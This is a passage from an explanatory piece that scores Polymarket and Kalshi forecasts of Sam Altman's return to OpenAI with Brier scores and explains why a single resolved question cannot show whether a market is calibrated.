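| Monday's low, by midday | Polymarket | 18% | 0.6724 |
| CoinDesk's report of 21 November | Polymarket | 55% | 0.2025 |
| Tuesday morning | Kalshi | 59% | 0.1681 |
| Late Tuesday afternoon | Kalshi | 78% | 0.0484 |
| After the announcement | Polymarket | about 98% | 0.0004 |

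There are no recorded prices to score for the Microsoft questions. The earlier example assumed an 80% chance that Altman would start at Microsoft if he didn't return to OpenAI. That implied a 72% chance that he would start there when the chance of his return was 10%, and a 36% chance when it was 55%. He didn't start there, so those forecasts would have had Brier scores of 0.5184 and 0.1296.

Later traders knew about the employees' letter and the renewed talks, and the last price came after the answer was public, so the improvement down the table does not show that the traders became more skillful. Similarly, Kalshi's 78% came most of a day after Polymarket's 55%, so the difference does not show that Kalshi was better. Comparing the sites would require their prices on the same question at the same moment.

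The scores also cannot show whether either market was well calibrated. A market is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the questions it prices at 10% resolve YES. A single question resolves only once, so it gives no frequency to compare with the price. If Altman's chance of returning really was 10% early on Monday, given what was public then, the price was right even though he returned. Correct forecasts of 10% score 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine, for an average of 0.09.

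His return is still some evidence that the 10% price was too low. Suppose an observer had thought 10% was ten times as likely as 50% to be the right figure. The return was five times as probable if the right figure was 50%, so the observer should now think 10% only twice as likely as 50%. An observer with different starting odds would reach a different ratio.

Testing calibration takes many questions. If a market is well calibrated, about ten out of 100 independent questions with a probability of 10% should resolve YES, but chance alone would usually put the number anywhere from four to 16. Even 100 questions would therefore not reliably distinguish a market whose 10% questions resolve YES 10% of the time in the long run from one where they do so 14% of the time.

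The many questions about the OpenAI crisis were not independent, so they do not provide such a sample. The directors' agreement to take Altman back affected the questions about his return, Shear's tenure, the new company and the Microsoft job. A single guess about the directors could therefore have made a trader wrong on all four or made them look like an expert.
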